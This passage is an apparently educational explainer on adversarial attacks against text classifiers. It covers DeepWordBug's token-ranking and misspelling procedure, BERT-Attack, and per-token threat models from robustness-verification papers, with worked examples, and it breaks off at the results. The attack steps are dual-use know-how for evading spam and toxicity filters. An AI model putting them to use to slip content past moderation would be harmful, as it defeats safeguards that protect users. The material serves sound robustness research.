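# Multi-frame adversarial attacks on text classifiers: DeepWordBug, BERT-Attack and their threat model

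## Text classifiers, adversarial examples and the meaning of "frame"

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes. Email services use classifiers to catch spam, companies use them to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and websites use them to flag abusive comments. An adversarial attack deliberately alters a text so that the classifier assigns it the wrong class, although a person would still understand it much as before.

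A one-frame attack may alter only one of the units that make up a text, while a multi-frame attack may alter several or all of them. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) use this division in *RNN-Guard*, their work on recurrent neural networks, classifiers that process a text one unit after another. They aim to prove that no small change to a given text can alter its label. They class two practical attacks as multi-frame: DeepWordBug, which misspells words, and BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to choose replacement words.

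### From text to label

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues introduced DeepWordBug in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018). They illustrate the method with the film review "this film has a special place in my heart", which a classifier should label positive.

The classifier first cuts the review into tokens, the units it works with. A word-level model produces nine tokens, one per word, while a character-level model produces 41, counting the spaces. Many recent models keep common words whole and break rare ones into pieces.

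Each token then becomes an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that the model looks up in a table. Zhang and colleagues used vectors of 50 numbers for some of their models and 300 for others. Words that people use in similar ways tend to have similar vectors, so whatever the network learns about "film" carries over in part to "movie". A word-level table has to stop somewhere, and every word missing from it gets the same entry, the unknown token. "Heart" has a vector of its own. Gao and colleagues change it to "herat", and if the table has no such entry, the model treats the misspelling like any other unfamiliar string. (Herat is also a city in Afghanistan, so a large table might well contain it, but few misspellings are words in their own right.)

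What happens next depends on the kind of network. A recurrent network takes the embeddings in order. It keeps a vector called the hidden state, which usually starts at zero, and at each step it computes a new hidden state from the current token and the previous state. In the simplest version the rule is

$$h^{(t)} = \tanh\left(W_x x^{(t)} + b_x + W_h h^{(t-1)} + b_h\right)$$

where $x^{(t)}$ is the embedding of token number $t$, the matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ hold numbers that the network learned in training, and tanh squeezes every value into the range between −1 and 1. After nine steps the hidden state carries some trace of the whole review. A change to "film", the second token, feeds into every hidden state from the second to the ninth, whereas a change to "heart" touches only the last. Two common variants, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), add gates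 that control how much of the old state survives each step.

One more matrix turns the final hidden state into class scores, one number per class: $y = W_o h^{(T)} + b_o$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. Suppose the review scores 2.1 for positive and −0.4 for negative. Softmax, the usual way to convert scores into probabilities, gives 92% and 8%. To change the label, an attacker has to push the negative score above the positive one.

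A transformer, the design behind BERT and most large language models, processes all the tokens together. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using a weighted mixture of the other tokens' vectors, with weights that depend on what the tokens are. Information from "heart" can therefore reach the vector for "special" directly, without passing through the three words between them. After the last layer, the model computes the class scores from the vectors, often from just one that represents the whole text.

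### Adversarial examples, and why text makes them awkward

Researchers first found adversarial examples in image classifiers, and the standard definition still reflects that origin. An image is a list $x$ of pixel values, and $F(x)$ is the label the classifier gives it. An adversarial example is an altered image $x' = x + \Delta x$ with a different label, $F(x') \neq F(x)$, where the size of the change $\Delta x$ stays below some limit. Gao and colleagues list three usual ways to measure that size. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, so an attacker under an $L_\infty$ limit may alter every pixel a little. The $L_2$ norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images. The $L_0$ norm is the number of pixels that differ, regardless of how much each one changes.

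*Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers* (2024) defines an adversarial example, for both images and text, by how it is made, which is by taking an example that the classifier labels correctly and making a small change that a human annotator does not notice. A "small" change is hard to define for text because you can't add 0.01 to a word like "heart". Gao and colleagues also point out that there is no established measure of the distance between two texts.

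They settle on edit distance, the smallest number of edits that turn one text into the other. It reflects how noticeable a change is fairly well, but it is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Changing one letter turns "now worth seeing" into "not worth seeing", while replacing a whole word with a synonym can change most of its letters and hardly alter the meaning. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows a sentence beginning "Perfect performance" that a classifier built on BERT labels positive with 99% confidence. When "Spotless" replaces "Perfect", the classifier labels the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

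Another option is to measure the change in embedding space, where norms do apply. But few points in that space correspond to actual words. Gao and colleagues describe an earlier attack that shifts a word's embedding and then takes the nearest real word. They object that a nearby word isn't guaranteed to have a similar meaning. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" often lie close together because they appear in similar sentences.

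Anyone designing an attack or a robustness proof has to choose what counts as a small change. DeepWordBug limits character edits, BERT-Attack limits how many words it replaces, and Zhang and colleagues limit how far each token's embedding may move. A guarantee about embeddings may not cover either attack.

### What the attacker knows and wants

A threat model describes what an attacker knows, is allowed to change and wants to achieve. The main distinction in what attackers know is between white-box and black-box access. A white-box attacker has the model, including its parameters, and can calculate how a small change in any embedding would affect the class scores. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and observe the outputs.

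The amount of output the attacker sees matters a good deal. DeepWordBug needs the model's scores because it compares them across different versions of a text. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) assumes a harder setting, in which the attacker sees only the label. An edit that lowers the positive score from 92% to 55% then looks the same to the attacker as one that has no effect, because the label is still positive.

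Gao and colleagues argue that black-box attacks are more realistic, since companies tend to run their classifiers on their own servers. Their example is Google's Perspective API, which rates how toxic a comment is and which anyone could query through a website. Zhang and colleagues instead assume a white-box attacker. This makes sense for a proof because a classifier that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, provided the weaker attacker makes only the kinds of change the proof covers.

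The attacker's goal may be untargeted (any wrong label will do) or targeted (the attacker wants one particular wrong label). With two classes, as for film reviews, the goals are the same. They differ for a classifier with more classes, such as one that sorts news by topic, where moving an article out of "sport" is easier than moving it into "politics" specifically.

### Two measures of success

Papers on text attacks report results using two measures that are easy to confuse. After-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of texts, among those the classifier originally labeled correctly, for which the attack finds a misclassified version.

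After-attack accuracy alone does not show whether the attack was strong or the classifier was poor from the start. For example, suppose that classifier A labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly before the attack and classifier B labels 60 correctly. The attack changes the label on 60 of A's correct reviews and 30 of B's, so both classifiers end up with an accuracy of 30%. The success rate is 60 out of 90, or 67%, against A, and 30 out of 60, or 50%, against B. If the attacker changes only texts that the classifier originally labeled correctly, the success rate equals one minus the ratio of after-attack accuracy to original accuracy.

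Morris and colleagues ran DeepWordBug against an LSTM trained on 3,000 film-review sentences. Accuracy fell from 77.30% to 23.46%, an attack success rate of about 70%.

Neither measure accounts for how much of the text the attacker changed or whether it still means the same, so an attack that replaced every review with gibberish could do very well on both. Some evaluations therefore include similarity in the score. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), an entry in a competition for generating adversarial texts, uses a score called BODEGA. It multiplies three numbers that measure whether the label changed, how close the meaning stayed to the original, and how close the characters stayed, so an attack that does badly on any one of them gets a low score.

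### Where "frame" comes from

The term "frame" comes from signals that unfold over time, such as video, where it means one still picture. In speech recognition, a frame is a short slice of sound. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the usual preprocessing splits a recording into frames, which may overlap, and turns each one into a vector. An LSTM then takes in one vector per time step. A recurrent network treats text the same way, with a word's embedding in place of a slice of sound, so people who work on such networks came to call a word a frame too. For text, "frame" means the same as the plainer term "token".

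Noise in audio covers the whole recording, so Ryou and colleagues let the attacker change every element of the input by a limited amount. Researchers became interested in attackers who can change only one frame when they turned to text. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) introduced *POPQORN*, one of the first methods for proving guarantees about recurrent networks. They derived formulas that allow every frame to change, and compared such uniform disturbance to camera noise. For text, they found changes to part of the input more interesting, because an adversarial text may escape notice by changing as few words as possible. They therefore asked how hard it is to manipulate "one single word (one input frame)". In their question-classification experiment, they computed a separate guarantee for each word, holding the others fixed.

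Two years later, Du, Ji and colleagues made much the same choice in *Cert-RNN*, for the same reason. They wrote that attackers usually try to disturb few words, so the paper's main tests concern "one single frame instead of all frames". Zhang and colleagues cite *Cert-RNN* for their division of attacks into one-frame and multi-frame, but conclude that multi-frame attacks are the kind that matters. They argue that changing one token is often not enough to change the label, so most attacks in practice keep altering tokens until the label changes.

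Ko and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues' DeepWordBug paper in support of studying single words, while Zhang and colleagues cite it as an example of a multi-frame attack. DeepWordBug is designed to keep the total amount of editing small, but it ranks the tokens by importance and then alters as many of the top ones as the attacker chooses. In the film review, Gao and colleagues mark two of the nine tokens as changed, the sixth and the ninth. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, that is a multi-frame attack, though a small one.

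The term is rare outside this line of work, and there is little sign that it has spread to other research on text since 2023. Most papers refer to word-level or multi-word attacks, or just describe the process. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023), a paper on undoing attacks by rewriting the text, describes an attacker who makes *k* successive changes, each lowering the probability of the true label, until the prediction is wrong. This is a multi-frame attack, at least when the changes fall on different tokens, although the paper doesn't use the term.

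The more common labels sort attacks by the unit that the attacker edits, not by how many units change. The survey *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) divides text attacks by whether they disturb characters, tokens or phrases, and puts DeepWordBug at the word level. Morris and colleagues list the same attack's operations as inserting, deleting, swapping and substituting characters. Both descriptions fit because DeepWordBug picks out words and then edits the letters inside them. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* classes BERT-Attack as word perturbation, in contrast to attacks that paraphrase a whole sentence. A word-level attack changes only one token if its first replacement succeeds.

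How many tokens an edit changes also depends on the classifier. Swapping two letters in "heart" changes one token in a word-level model but two in a character-level model. Du and colleagues used characters as tokens when they tested classifiers that detect malicious web addresses, so a single-frame guarantee for those classifiers doesn't cover even one swapped pair of letters.

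## The threat model that limits how far each token may move

Zhang and colleagues let the attacker shift each token's embedding by a distance of at most ε, the per-token norm limit. The set of permitted changes is easy to write down, and one can use it to work out what an attacker gains by changing several tokens instead of one.

### The permitted changes

A text of $T$ tokens reaches the classifier as a sequence of embeddings, $X_c = [x_c^{(1)}, \dots, x_c^{(T)}]$, where the $c$ marks the clean text. Around each embedding there is a ball containing every point within distance ε:

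$$\mathcal{S}^{(t)} = \{x : \|x - x_c^{(t)}\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

The letter $p$ selects the norm: $p = 2$ for straight-line distance, $p = \infty$ for the largest single change.

Zhang and colleagues build two sets from these balls. In $\mathcal{S}_1$, one token moves within its ball and the others stay put. In $\mathcal{S}_2$, every token may move, each within its own ball:

$$\mathcal{S}_1 = \bigcup_{t=1}^{T} \{X : x^{(t)} \in \mathcal{S}^{(t)},\; x^{(s)} = x_c^{(s)} \text{ for all } s \neq t\}$$

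$$\mathcal{S}_2 = \{X : x^{(t)} \in \mathcal{S}^{(t)} \text{ for all } t\}$$

The subscript in $\mathcal{S}_2$ is only a label and doesn't mean two tokens. Ko and colleagues had already used this set in their formulas.

If a text has two tokens and each embedding is a single number, both sets can be drawn with the first token's number on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical. $\mathcal{S}_1$ is a plus sign centred on the clean text, with arms of length ε, and $\mathcal{S}_2$ is the square that encloses it. Zhang and colleagues draw $\mathcal{S}_2$ as a circle, which doesn't quite match their definition because it leaves out the square's corners. At a corner, both tokens have moved as far as they are allowed to, and an attacker often does best there.

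Most attacks on text fall somewhere between changing one token and changing all of them, so a third set is useful:

$$\mathcal{S}_{\le k} = \{X \in \mathcal{S}_2 : x^{(t)} \neq x_c^{(t)} \text{ for at most } k \text{ tokens}\}$$

Setting $k = 1$ gives $\mathcal{S}_1$, and $k = T$ gives $\mathcal{S}_2$. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a close relative of the k-token set. It fixes in advance which positions the attacker may alter and lets each of those embeddings move by up to ε. The k-token set is the union of such sets over every choice of $k$ positions. For a text of 20 tokens and $k = 3$, there are 1,140 choices. To prove that a classifier withstands every three-token change, one must check either all 1,140 or $\mathcal{S}_2$, which contains them all. Checking $\mathcal{S}_2$ is simpler but stricter, because a classifier can withstand any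 three changes and still fail when all 20 tokens move.

### The rest of the threat model

Zhang and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who adds ℓ∞ noise to the embeddings and succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. They perturb embeddings partly for convenience. Unlike words and characters, which are discrete, embeddings vary continuously, so a few numbers can describe every possible attack at once. The paper also cites the view that attacks on embeddings are more powerful than attacks that replace a few characters or words. It leaves word substitution and character injection to future work.

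The definitions also fix the length of the text, although Zhang and colleagues don't list this as an assumption. Every sequence in $\mathcal{S}_2$ has $T$ tokens, and the limit compares each token with the clean token in the same position. If an attacker adds "honestly" at the start of a nine-token review, the result has ten tokens, so it lies outside $\mathcal{S}_2$ however large ε is.

Within those limits, the modeled attacker can move a token's embedding to any point in the ball, including the many points that match no word and so are unavailable to a real attacker. But a real edit replaces the embedding with another entry in the embedding table, which may lie outside the ball.

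With ℓ∞ noise, the division into tokens stops mattering once every token may move. Join the nine embeddings of a review end to end, at 50 numbers each, and the input is a single list of 450 numbers. The ℓ∞ distance between two such lists is the largest difference in any of the 450 places, which is the same as the largest of the nine per-token distances:

$$\|X - X_c\|_\infty = \max_t \|x^{(t)} - x_c^{(t)}\|_\infty$$

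The whole input therefore lies within ε of the clean one exactly when every token lies within ε of its clean version, and $\mathcal{S}_2$ is the ordinary ℓ∞ ball around the whole input. The ℓ∞ limit for images works the same way. At ε = 0.03, the value Zhang and colleagues use for film reviews, each of the 450 numbers may rise or fall by up to 0.03.

For other norms, Ko and colleagues note that when each of $T$ frames may move by ε, the whole input may move by $T^{1/p}\varepsilon$. For nine tokens and the ℓ2 norm, that is 3ε. $\mathcal{S}_2$ is then smaller than the ball of radius 3ε that contains it, since the ball also includes inputs in which one token has moved by 3ε and the others have not moved.

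### From many changes to one, and back

A classifier is robust on a set of inputs around a clean text if it labels every input in the set correctly. Zhang and colleagues prove that robustness to multi-frame attacks implies robustness to one-frame attacks. In any input in $\mathcal{S}_1$, one token lies within its ball and the others haven't moved, so they are at distance zero from their clean positions and lie within their balls too. Every input in $\mathcal{S}_1$ therefore belongs to $\mathcal{S}_2$, so a classifier that is correct everywhere on $\mathcal{S}_2$ is also correct everywhere on $\mathcal{S}_1$. The same reasoning applies to $\mathcal{S}_{\le k}$ for any $k$.

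The theorem compares attackers with the same ε. A classifier may withstand small movements of every token and still fail when one token moves far.

Zhang and colleagues also state that robustness to one-frame attacks doesn't guarantee robustness to multi-frame attacks, but their argument for this is looser. They show that $\mathcal{S}_2$ contains inputs outside $\mathcal{S}_1$ and observe that a guarantee on $\mathcal{S}_1$ leaves the labels of those inputs uncertain, so adversarial examples may exist among them. This doesn't prove that such examples ever exist. A proof needs a classifier that withstands every one-token change but fails when several tokens change. A linear classifier is enough, and it also shows how much each additional token helps the attacker.

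### How much each additional token adds

To change the label, the attacker has to bring the margin below zero. The margin $m$ is the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. (With more than two classes there is a margin for each wrong class, and the attacker needs only one of them to turn negative.) For small changes, a linear formula approximates the new margin:

$$m(X_c + \delta) \approx m(X_c) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t \cdot \delta_t$$

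Here $\delta_t$ is the change to token $t$'s embedding, and $g_t$ is the gradient, which gives how fast the margin rises as each number in that embedding increases. The formula is exact for a classifier whose scores are linear in the embeddings.

Hölder's inequality limits what the attacker can achieve with one token:

$$|g_t \cdot \delta_t| \le \|g_t\|_q \, \|\delta_t\|_p \le \varepsilon \|g_t\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

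The norm with subscript $q$ is the dual of the norm that measures the change. For ℓ∞ noise, it is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. Suppose a token's embedding has three numbers and the margin's gradient with respect to them is (2, −1, 1), which has an ℓ1 norm of 4. With ε = 0.1, the attacker lowers the first and third numbers by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. The margin falls by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4, which equals ε times the norm, so the attacker can reach the limit.

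The contributions of different tokens add up, and each token has its own ball, so moving one token leaves as much room as before to move another. An attacker who may change one token should choose the one with the largest gradient norm. An attacker who may change $k$ tokens should choose the $k$ largest, and lowers the margin by

$$\varepsilon \, (n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_k)$$

where $n_1 \ge n_2 \ge \dots$ are the gradient norms in descending order. Ko and colleagues arrive at a sum of the same shape in their guarantees, as do Shi and colleagues for the positions they allow to change. They use slopes that bound the network's behaviour over the whole permitted region, where this derivation uses the gradient at a single point.

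Suppose a linear classifier labels the five-token text "a truly special little film" as positive with a margin of 0.8. The gradient norms are 4 for "special", 3 for "truly", 2 for "film" and 1 each for "little" and "a". The table gives the effect of the best attack at ε = 0.1 and the ε at which the margin would reach zero.

| Tokens changed | Reduction in margin | Margin left | ε at which the margin reaches zero |
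|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.114 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.089 |
| 4 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 0.073 |

At ε = 0.1, changing one or two tokens cannot alter the label, but changing three can. This classifier is robust on $\mathcal{S}_1$ but not on $\mathcal{S}_2$, so it is a counterexample to the converse.

The last column is the margin divided by the sum of the gradient norms. Ko and colleagues use a similar division to estimate how much movement a recurrent network can tolerate when all its frames may change. They replace each gradient norm with an estimate of its largest value near the clean input. Because these are estimates, the resulting score is not a guarantee.

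How much an attacker gains by changing more tokens depends heavily on how evenly the gradient norms are spread. If all five norms were 4, changing five tokens would lower the margin five times as much as changing one. If "special" had a norm of 4 and the rest had norms close to zero, changing the other four as well would lower the margin only slightly more.

### Part of the advantage is a larger budget

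In the example, changing all five tokens reduces the margin by 11ε, 2.75 times the 4ε from changing the best single token. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because changing five tokens also moves the whole input further. In the ℓ2 norm, moving five tokens by 0.1 each moves the input by $\sqrt{5} \times 0.1 \approx 0.224$, compared with 0.1 for one token.

To separate the two effects, suppose that the attacker has a fixed total ℓ2 distance $D$ to divide among the tokens, and read the five gradient norms as ℓ2 norms. The best plan is to move each token in proportion to its gradient norm, which lowers the margin by

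$$D\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2 + 2^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} = D\sqrt{31} \approx 5.57D$$

Moving only "special", by the full distance $D$, lowers the margin by $4D$. An attacker who moves every token now lowers it only about 1.39 times as much. If an attacker could move "special" alone by the full 0.224, the margin would fall by 0.89, which would be enough to change the label.

With $T$ equally important tokens, the advantage of changing them all rather than just one is a factor of $T$ under a per-token limit and $\sqrt{T}$ under a fixed ℓ2 total. If the limit is on the sum of the distances, there is no advantage, because the attacker can do no better than move only the token with the largest gradient norm. The ℓ∞ limit that Zhang and colleagues use applies to each token separately, so moving one token doesn't reduce how far another may move.

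How much stronger a multi-frame attack is depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Under a per-token limit, the attack is stronger partly because it spreads the change over several tokens and partly because it is allowed a larger total change.

### Counting the possible texts

An attacker who replaces words has no continuous ball to move in, only a list of substitutes for each word. The number of possible texts is then finite. For $N$ words with $s$ substitutes each, the number of texts with at most $k$ replacements is

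$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{N}{j} s^j$$

Each term is the number of ways to choose $j$ words times the number of ways to replace them. If a 20-word review has ten substitutes for every word, allowing at most one replacement gives 201 possible texts, including the original. Allowing up to three gives 1,159,201, and allowing any number gives $11^{20}$, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰, because each word can stay the same or become one of its ten substitutes.

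At a thousand queries a second, an attacker could test all 201 texts in a fifth of a second and the 1.16 million in about 19 minutes. Testing every combination would take about 21 billion years.

Zhang and colleagues make a similar rough count for their two sets. They add the sizes of the balls for $\mathcal{S}_1$ and multiply them for $\mathcal{S}_2$, and use the gap to explain why methods designed for one-frame attacks do badly against multi-frame ones. The count can't be literal for balls, which contain infinitely many points, but it works well for lists of substitutes. For those, the product is exactly $11^{20}$, while the sum is 220 instead of the correct 201 because it counts the unaltered text 20 times.

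A large number of possible texts doesn't by itself make a classifier vulnerable, though. If a classifier ignores 19 of the 20 words, an attacker still has 6.7 × 10²⁰ texts to choose from, but can achieve no more than by changing the one word that matters. The gradient norms are a better guide to how much the extra changes help. The count mainly shows how hard it is to search for the best combination, or to rule out every combination by testing.

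### Where the linear account fails

If the margin were linear, the search would be easy despite the huge number of possible texts. The attacker could find the best substitute for each word separately, rank the words by how much their best substitutes help, and replace the top $k$. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proves that this solves the linear version of the problem. Finding the best replacement of at most $k$ words for an arbitrary classifier is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the length of the text, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

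Attacks that rely on the linear version succeed less often in practice. Lei and colleagues compared methods that could replace up to 20% of the words in Yelp reviews. A purely gradient-based method changed the label in 9.1% of cases, compared with 45.0% for a method that tested actual replacements one at a time. They point out that a gradient only describes how the classifier behaves very close to the clean text, while the embeddings of two synonyms may be far apart.

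The gradient doesn't account for saturation. Suppose a recurrent network's hidden state is a single number computed with tanh, which flattens out towards −1 and 1. If the input to tanh starts at 0 and a changed word adds 1, the output rises by 0.76. A second changed word that adds another 1 raises it by only 0.20. A linear estimate from the gradient at the start would give a rise of 1 each time.

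But if the input starts at −2, where tanh is also nearly flat, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.07 from the first word. The actual rise is 0.20, and the second word then adds 0.76. The output of a classifier that looks insensitive to small changes can therefore change quickly once the attacker has changed the first word.

In a network, the effect of changing one word also usually depends on the other words, so changing two may achieve more or less than the sum of their separate effects. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, measured an example on a BERT classifier trained on film reviews. Substituting in the word "get" raised the probability of the negative label by 2.92 millionths when it was the only change, and by 4.77 millionths when the attacker had already substituted in "cinema" elsewhere in the sentence.

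Neither change came close to altering the prediction, since the probability of the negative label stayed near 0.003%. The interaction doesn't come from softmax alone, although at very low probabilities softmax turns equal increases in score into growing increases in probability. When the figures are converted back to differences in score, "get" still adds more after "cinema" (about 0.16) than on its own (about 0.11). One example can't show how common such interactions are, but it disproves any rule that each further change must achieve less than the last.

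### When greedy search is good enough

Checking every combination is impractical, so many attacks search greedily. The attacker tries every allowed replacement of every word, keeps the one that helps most, and repeats this with the remaining words. For the 20-word review with ten substitutes per word, three rounds take 200 + 190 + 180 = 570 queries, compared with 1.16 million for all combinations. Greedy search can miss the best set of three changes because that set may not include the best single change.

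Lei and colleagues asked when this matters. They define a function $f(A)$ as the highest score that the attacker can reach for the wrong class by changing only words at the positions in the set $A$. The function is submodular if a new position always adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains it:

$$f(A \cup \{i\}) - f(A) \ge f(C \cup \{i\}) - f(C) \quad \text{whenever } A \subseteq C \text{ and } i \notin C$$

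This inequality describes diminishing returns, and a linear margin satisfies it with both sides equal. Lei and colleagues apply the classical result that when $f$ is submodular and never falls as the set grows, greedy search reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

That guarantee applies to the score, not the label. If the best set of three words would lower the margin by 0.9, greedy search is guaranteed to lower it by only about 0.57. If the margin starts at 0.8, the greedy attack may therefore fail even though a successful one exists. The usual greedy attack also departs from the theorem by keeping its earlier substitutes fixed. $f(A)$ assumes the best combination of substitutes for the chosen positions, so a search that followed the theorem exactly would reconsider earlier substitutes at each step.

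Lei and colleagues then prove that $f$ is submodular for two kinds of network. One is a simplified convolutional network, in which filters scan the text in short windows and each filter passes on only its strongest response. This produces diminishing returns, because once a replacement has triggered a filter strongly, another one adds to that filter's output only if it triggers the filter more strongly. But the proof requires windows that don't overlap, a final layer without negative weights, and replacements that never weaken any filter's response, and it leaves out softmax.

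The other is a recurrent network whose hidden state is a single number. The recurrent and output weights must be positive, and the activation function must be concave, meaning that its slope never increases. Lei and colleagues show that, under these conditions, a given increase in the hidden state affects the output less when the attacker has altered more of the other time steps. Concavity rules out the case in which tanh starts at −2 and the second change achieves more than the first. Tanh is concave only for positive inputs, so an ordinary recurrent network doesn't generally meet the condition. The LSTM that Lei and colleagues attacked had 512 hidden units, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

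They call submodularity a natural assumption, and it may be a fair approximation for networks like these two, but the BERT example shows that it doesn't hold for text classifiers in general. Liu and colleagues therefore extend greedy search so that at each step it can undo an earlier replacement or exchange one replacement for another, as well as replace another word. The search stops when none of these moves helps. It changed labels more often than greedy search throughout their tests, which suggests that early choices are sometimes mistakes. They also prove a guarantee that doesn't require submodularity, although it weakens as the function gets further from submodular.

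Many practical attacks search less than greedy search does. They score each word once, sort the words by importance, and then work down the list, looking for the best substitute for each. For the 20-word review, ranking the words takes 20 queries, and trying ten substitutes for each of the top three takes another 30. The total is 50 queries, compared with 570 for greedy search, but the attacker never updates the ranking after a change, so the ranking doesn't account for interactions between words.

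## How DeepWordBug misspells the words a classifier relies on

DeepWordBug also scores each token once and works down the list, but it makes a random spelling mistake in each of the top-ranked tokens instead of looking for the best substitute.

### Four ways to rank the tokens

A white-box attacker could estimate how much a token matters by multiplying the change in the token by the gradient. Gao and colleagues start from this estimate and point out that a black-box attacker can't compute either part, because the gradient depends on hidden parameters and there is no obvious way to subtract one word from another. DeepWordBug instead submits versions of the text with and without a token and compares the outputs.

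Let $P$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the text's original label, and $u$ the unknown token. The four importance scores for token $x_i$ in a text of $n$ tokens are:

$$\text{Replace-1} = P(x_1, \dots, x_n) - P(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, u, x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n)$$

$$\text{Temporal Head} = P(x_1, \dots, x_i) - P(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

$$\text{Temporal Tail} = P(x_i, \dots, x_n) - P(x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n)$$

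$$\text{Combined} = \text{Temporal Head} + \lambda \cdot \text{Temporal Tail}$$

Replace-1 removes one token and keeps the rest of the text. Temporal Head measures what a token adds to the words before it, and Temporal Tail measures what it adds to the words after it. λ is the weight of the Temporal Tail score.

For the review "this film has a special place in my heart", suppose that the classifier gives the full text a 0.92 probability of being positive and an empty text 0.50. With invented probabilities for the shorter versions and λ = 1, the three highest Combined scores are:

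| Word | Temporal Head | Temporal Tail | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| special | 0.68 − 0.54 = 0.14 | 0.91 − 0.86 = 0.05 | 0.19 |
| place | 0.78 − 0.68 = 0.10 | 0.86 − 0.74 = 0.12 | 0.22 |
| heart | 0.92 − 0.79 = 0.13 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.33 |

In the first row, the probability is 0.68 for "this film has a special" and 0.54 for "this film has a". The other six words score 0.03 or less. An attacker who can misspell two words would use the Combined score to choose "heart" and "place", the same two words that Gao and colleagues alter in their version of the example. With the Temporal Head score alone, the attacker would choose "special" and "heart".

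Ranking the words in this review takes 10 queries with Replace-1 and 18 with the Combined score. Gao and colleagues note that a recurrent network can produce every Temporal Head score in one pass, because its hidden state after the first five words is the same as if the text ended there. But this requires the output at every step, and a black-box attacker normally gets only the final output.

The implementation of DeepWordBug in OpenAttack, an independent toolkit, sorts words in ascending order whichever score the user selects. This is correct for the default, OpenAttack's version of Replace-1, which records the probability that remains after the replacement. With the other three scores, it puts the least important words first, so a user who selects one of them is testing something close to the opposite of the published attack.

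### Four kinds of spelling mistake

DeepWordBug alters a word in one of four ways. It can swap two adjacent letters ("heart" becomes "herat"), substitute a random letter ("hexrt"), delete a letter ("hert") or insert one ("heaxrt"). Gao and colleagues measure each edit by its edit distance. A swap counts as 2, because it changes the letters in two positions, and each of the others counts as 1. The edit budget B limits the total edit distance for the text.

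Against a word-level model, DeepWordBug mostly erases words. The model's vocabulary usually has no entry for a misspelling, so the model maps "hexrt" to the unknown token, though a person can still tell that it means "heart".

A misspelling can also turn out to be a real word, especially when the original word is short. Deleting one letter from "heart" gives five possible results, and three of them ("hart", "heat" and "hear") are words. The classifier may still change its label, but a reader sees a different word instead of an obvious typing error. Gao and colleagues consider this very unlikely because there are 26⁷, or about 8 billion, strings of seven letters and a typical dictionary has no more than 30,000 words. Their argument would work if words were spread evenly among all possible strings, but many short words differ from each other by only one letter.

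Collisions don't seem to have mattered much in the experiments. On AG's News, a collection of news articles in four topics, the choice of edit made little difference to the classifier's accuracy, except for swapping. Swapping did worse because each swap counts as 2 toward the edit limit, so the attack could change only half as many words. Changing the model's dictionary size between 5,000 and 20,000 words also had very little effect.

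Against a character-level model, where each token is a character, DeepWordBug ranks individual characters and replaces the top ones with spaces. This doesn't require an unknown token, and it leaves the rest of the word in the input. In one AG's News example, replacing one letter in "could" and one in "reform" with spaces changed the predicted topic of an article about a Saudi trial from world news to science and technology.

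### Spending the whole budget

The rest of the algorithm is short:

1. Compute the importance score of every token.
2. Sort the tokens from highest to lowest.
3. Edit the token at the top of the list, add the cost to a running total and go on to the next.
4. When the total reaches B, stop and return the text.

After the ranking, DeepWordBug never queries the classifier again, so it keeps editing until it reaches its limit even if the first misspelling changes the label. The published algorithm doesn't check whether an edit has succeeded, although Zhang and colleagues describe both DeepWordBug and BERT-Attack as altering more tokens until they find an adversarial example. OpenAttack's version similarly edits a fixed number of words, five by default, and tests the final text once.

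The number of edits in DeepWordBug's results is therefore the number the attacker was allowed, and many texts may have needed fewer. A later edit can also undo the effect of an earlier one. If the fifth misspelling changes the label and the twelfth changes it back, the attack fails on that text, even though stopping after the fifth would have worked.

Unnecessary edits also make the text harder to read. Vijayaraghavan (2019) warns in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* that excessive misspelling may change the meaning irreversibly. One of Gao and colleagues' own examples comes fairly close to this. The attack altered 14 of the 23 words in an email about a gas pipeline, which then begins "sujbect woulg yuo hvae".

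### What the attack achieved

Gao and colleagues tested DeepWordBug on two models and eight datasets, with B = 30. The models were Word-LSTM, a recurrent network that takes in whole words, and Char-CNN, a convolutional network that takes in characters. Besides AG's News, the datasets were DBPedia encyclopedia entries, Yahoo! Answers questions, two sets each of Amazon and Yelp reviews, and emails from the energy company Enron, which the models sorted into spam and legitimate mail.

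The paper calls both of these 2018 models state of the art, but BERT came out later that year, and many later classifiers break an unfamiliar word into pieces instead of discarding it. The results show how badly misspellings could mislead the classifiers of the time, but they are weak evidence about current ones.

The paper reports relative loss of accuracy, so a fall from 90% to 45% counts as a loss of 50%. The averages over the eight datasets were:

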